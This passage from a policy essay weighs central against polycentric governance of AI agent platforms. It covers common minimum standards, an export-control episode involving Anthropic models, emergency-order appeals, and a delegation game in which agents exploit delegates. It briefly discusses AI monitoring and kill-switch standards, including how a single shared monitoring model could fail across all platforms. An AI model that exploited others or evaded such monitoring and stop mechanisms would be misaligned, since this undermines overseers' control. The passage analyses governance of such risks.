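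Stern also qualified the right to organise, arguing that higher authorities should help smaller units make their own rules but may have to restrict a unit's autonomy where it can shift burdens onto others. This argument is the main theoretical support for a minimum level of central control, but it doesn't require the centre to manage everything. Stern criticised earlier research for assuming that only an all-powerful central authority could control global problems.

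### The case for many centres

A distant authority may act quickly and still make the wrong decision, because operators know better than it does which jobs are urgent. Central bodies can also become slow. Vincent Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren warned that one metropolitan government might take two or three years to improve a pavement, even when the residents were paying for it.

Having several centres of authority also helps operators discover mistakes. If one platform limits agents to 600 requests an hour and another allows 1,000, operators can compare the results. With a single worldwide limit, nobody would know whether a different one would have worked better, and a mistake in the rule would affect every platform.

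*Design Principles for Local and Global Commons* argues that lessons from small commons apply to international cooperation because the problems are similar in substance and share an underlying logic. It also gives another reason to protect small units, which is that a global regime is unlikely to last if it undermines the conditions for local cooperation. A law that made every platform replace its own dispute procedure with a distant court could undermine those conditions.

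Central power is also more valuable to capture, because a company that influences the only regulator can shut out its rivals everywhere instead of just gaining an advantage on one platform. A government may also use safety powers for other purposes.

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department showed both the reach and the risk of such power when it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after reviewing national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

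For supporters of central control, the order shows that a state can stop a model at its source without first persuading thousands of platforms. But *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the department never explained the restrictions. Without published reasons, outsiders can't judge whether the danger justified the order, and other developers can't learn what to avoid. The order is therefore evidence that central power works quickly, but not that it works well. It would also have been much less effective against a model whose weights people had already downloaded.

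### A common minimum with local rules above it

Most of the disagreement is about particular rules, and the two risk formulas help show which ones to set centrally and which to leave to local users. A central minimum standard is most useful where one lax decision-making centre can harm outsiders and the damage is hard to repair. Where the damage stays inside one resource pool, its users can set their own rules and learn from the results.

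| Rule | What happens if one centre is lax | Can anyone repair the damage? | Suitable level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly quotas | Its own service slows down | Yes, usually within hours | Platform and its users |
| Priority in a queue | Some of its own users wait | Usually | Platform and its users |
| A named operator for each agent | Banned operators can return and reach other services | Partly | Common minimum |
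| Signed releases of shared tools | Agents elsewhere may load an altered tool | Often not | Common minimum |
| Ability to stop an agent quickly | It can keep attacking other services | Depends on its permissions | Common minimum, with local methods |

Suppose a minimum standard cuts each centre's chance of letting a harmful agent through from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. With five independent centres, the risk that at least one fails falls from 41 to about 5 per cent. Each centre could still adopt stricter rules.

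The standard should specify results and let each centre choose its tools. For instance, it could require every platform to be able to stop an agent within a minute. If it required them all to use the same monitoring model, one flaw in that model could make monitoring fail on every platform at once. Identity checks can shut out small operators, so these operators need a say in the standard and perhaps a free way to comply.

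A minimum standard applies everywhere, so nobody can escape a bad one by moving to another centre. The authority that sets it therefore needs other restraints. An emergency order could expire after two weeks unless the authority publishes its reasons and renews it, and a body that had no part in the order could hear appeals. Some reasons, such as the details of an unrepaired security flaw, may have to stay secret for a time, but the appeal body could still see them. Under these rules, the Commerce Department could have acted just as fast in June, but it would have had to explain its decision, at least to the appeal body.

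In the delegation game, a central rule could support local groups instead of replacing them. If an outside auditor caught half of all exploitation and made the centre repay what it took, the centre's expected gain per delegate would fall from 0.4 to 0.2 a round, raising the maximum group size from seven to ten. Thirty agents would then need three centres instead of five and would pay lower fees.

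If centres can replace a lost delegate after one epoch, repayment alone is a much weaker deterrent. In a group of seven, the auditor would have to catch about 94 per cent of exploitation to deter it. Adding a fine equal to the amount taken would lower that to about 47 per cent. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues did not simulate an auditor, but adding one to their game would be easy and would test whether Luna and Sol respond better to a central penalty than they did to the loss of members.
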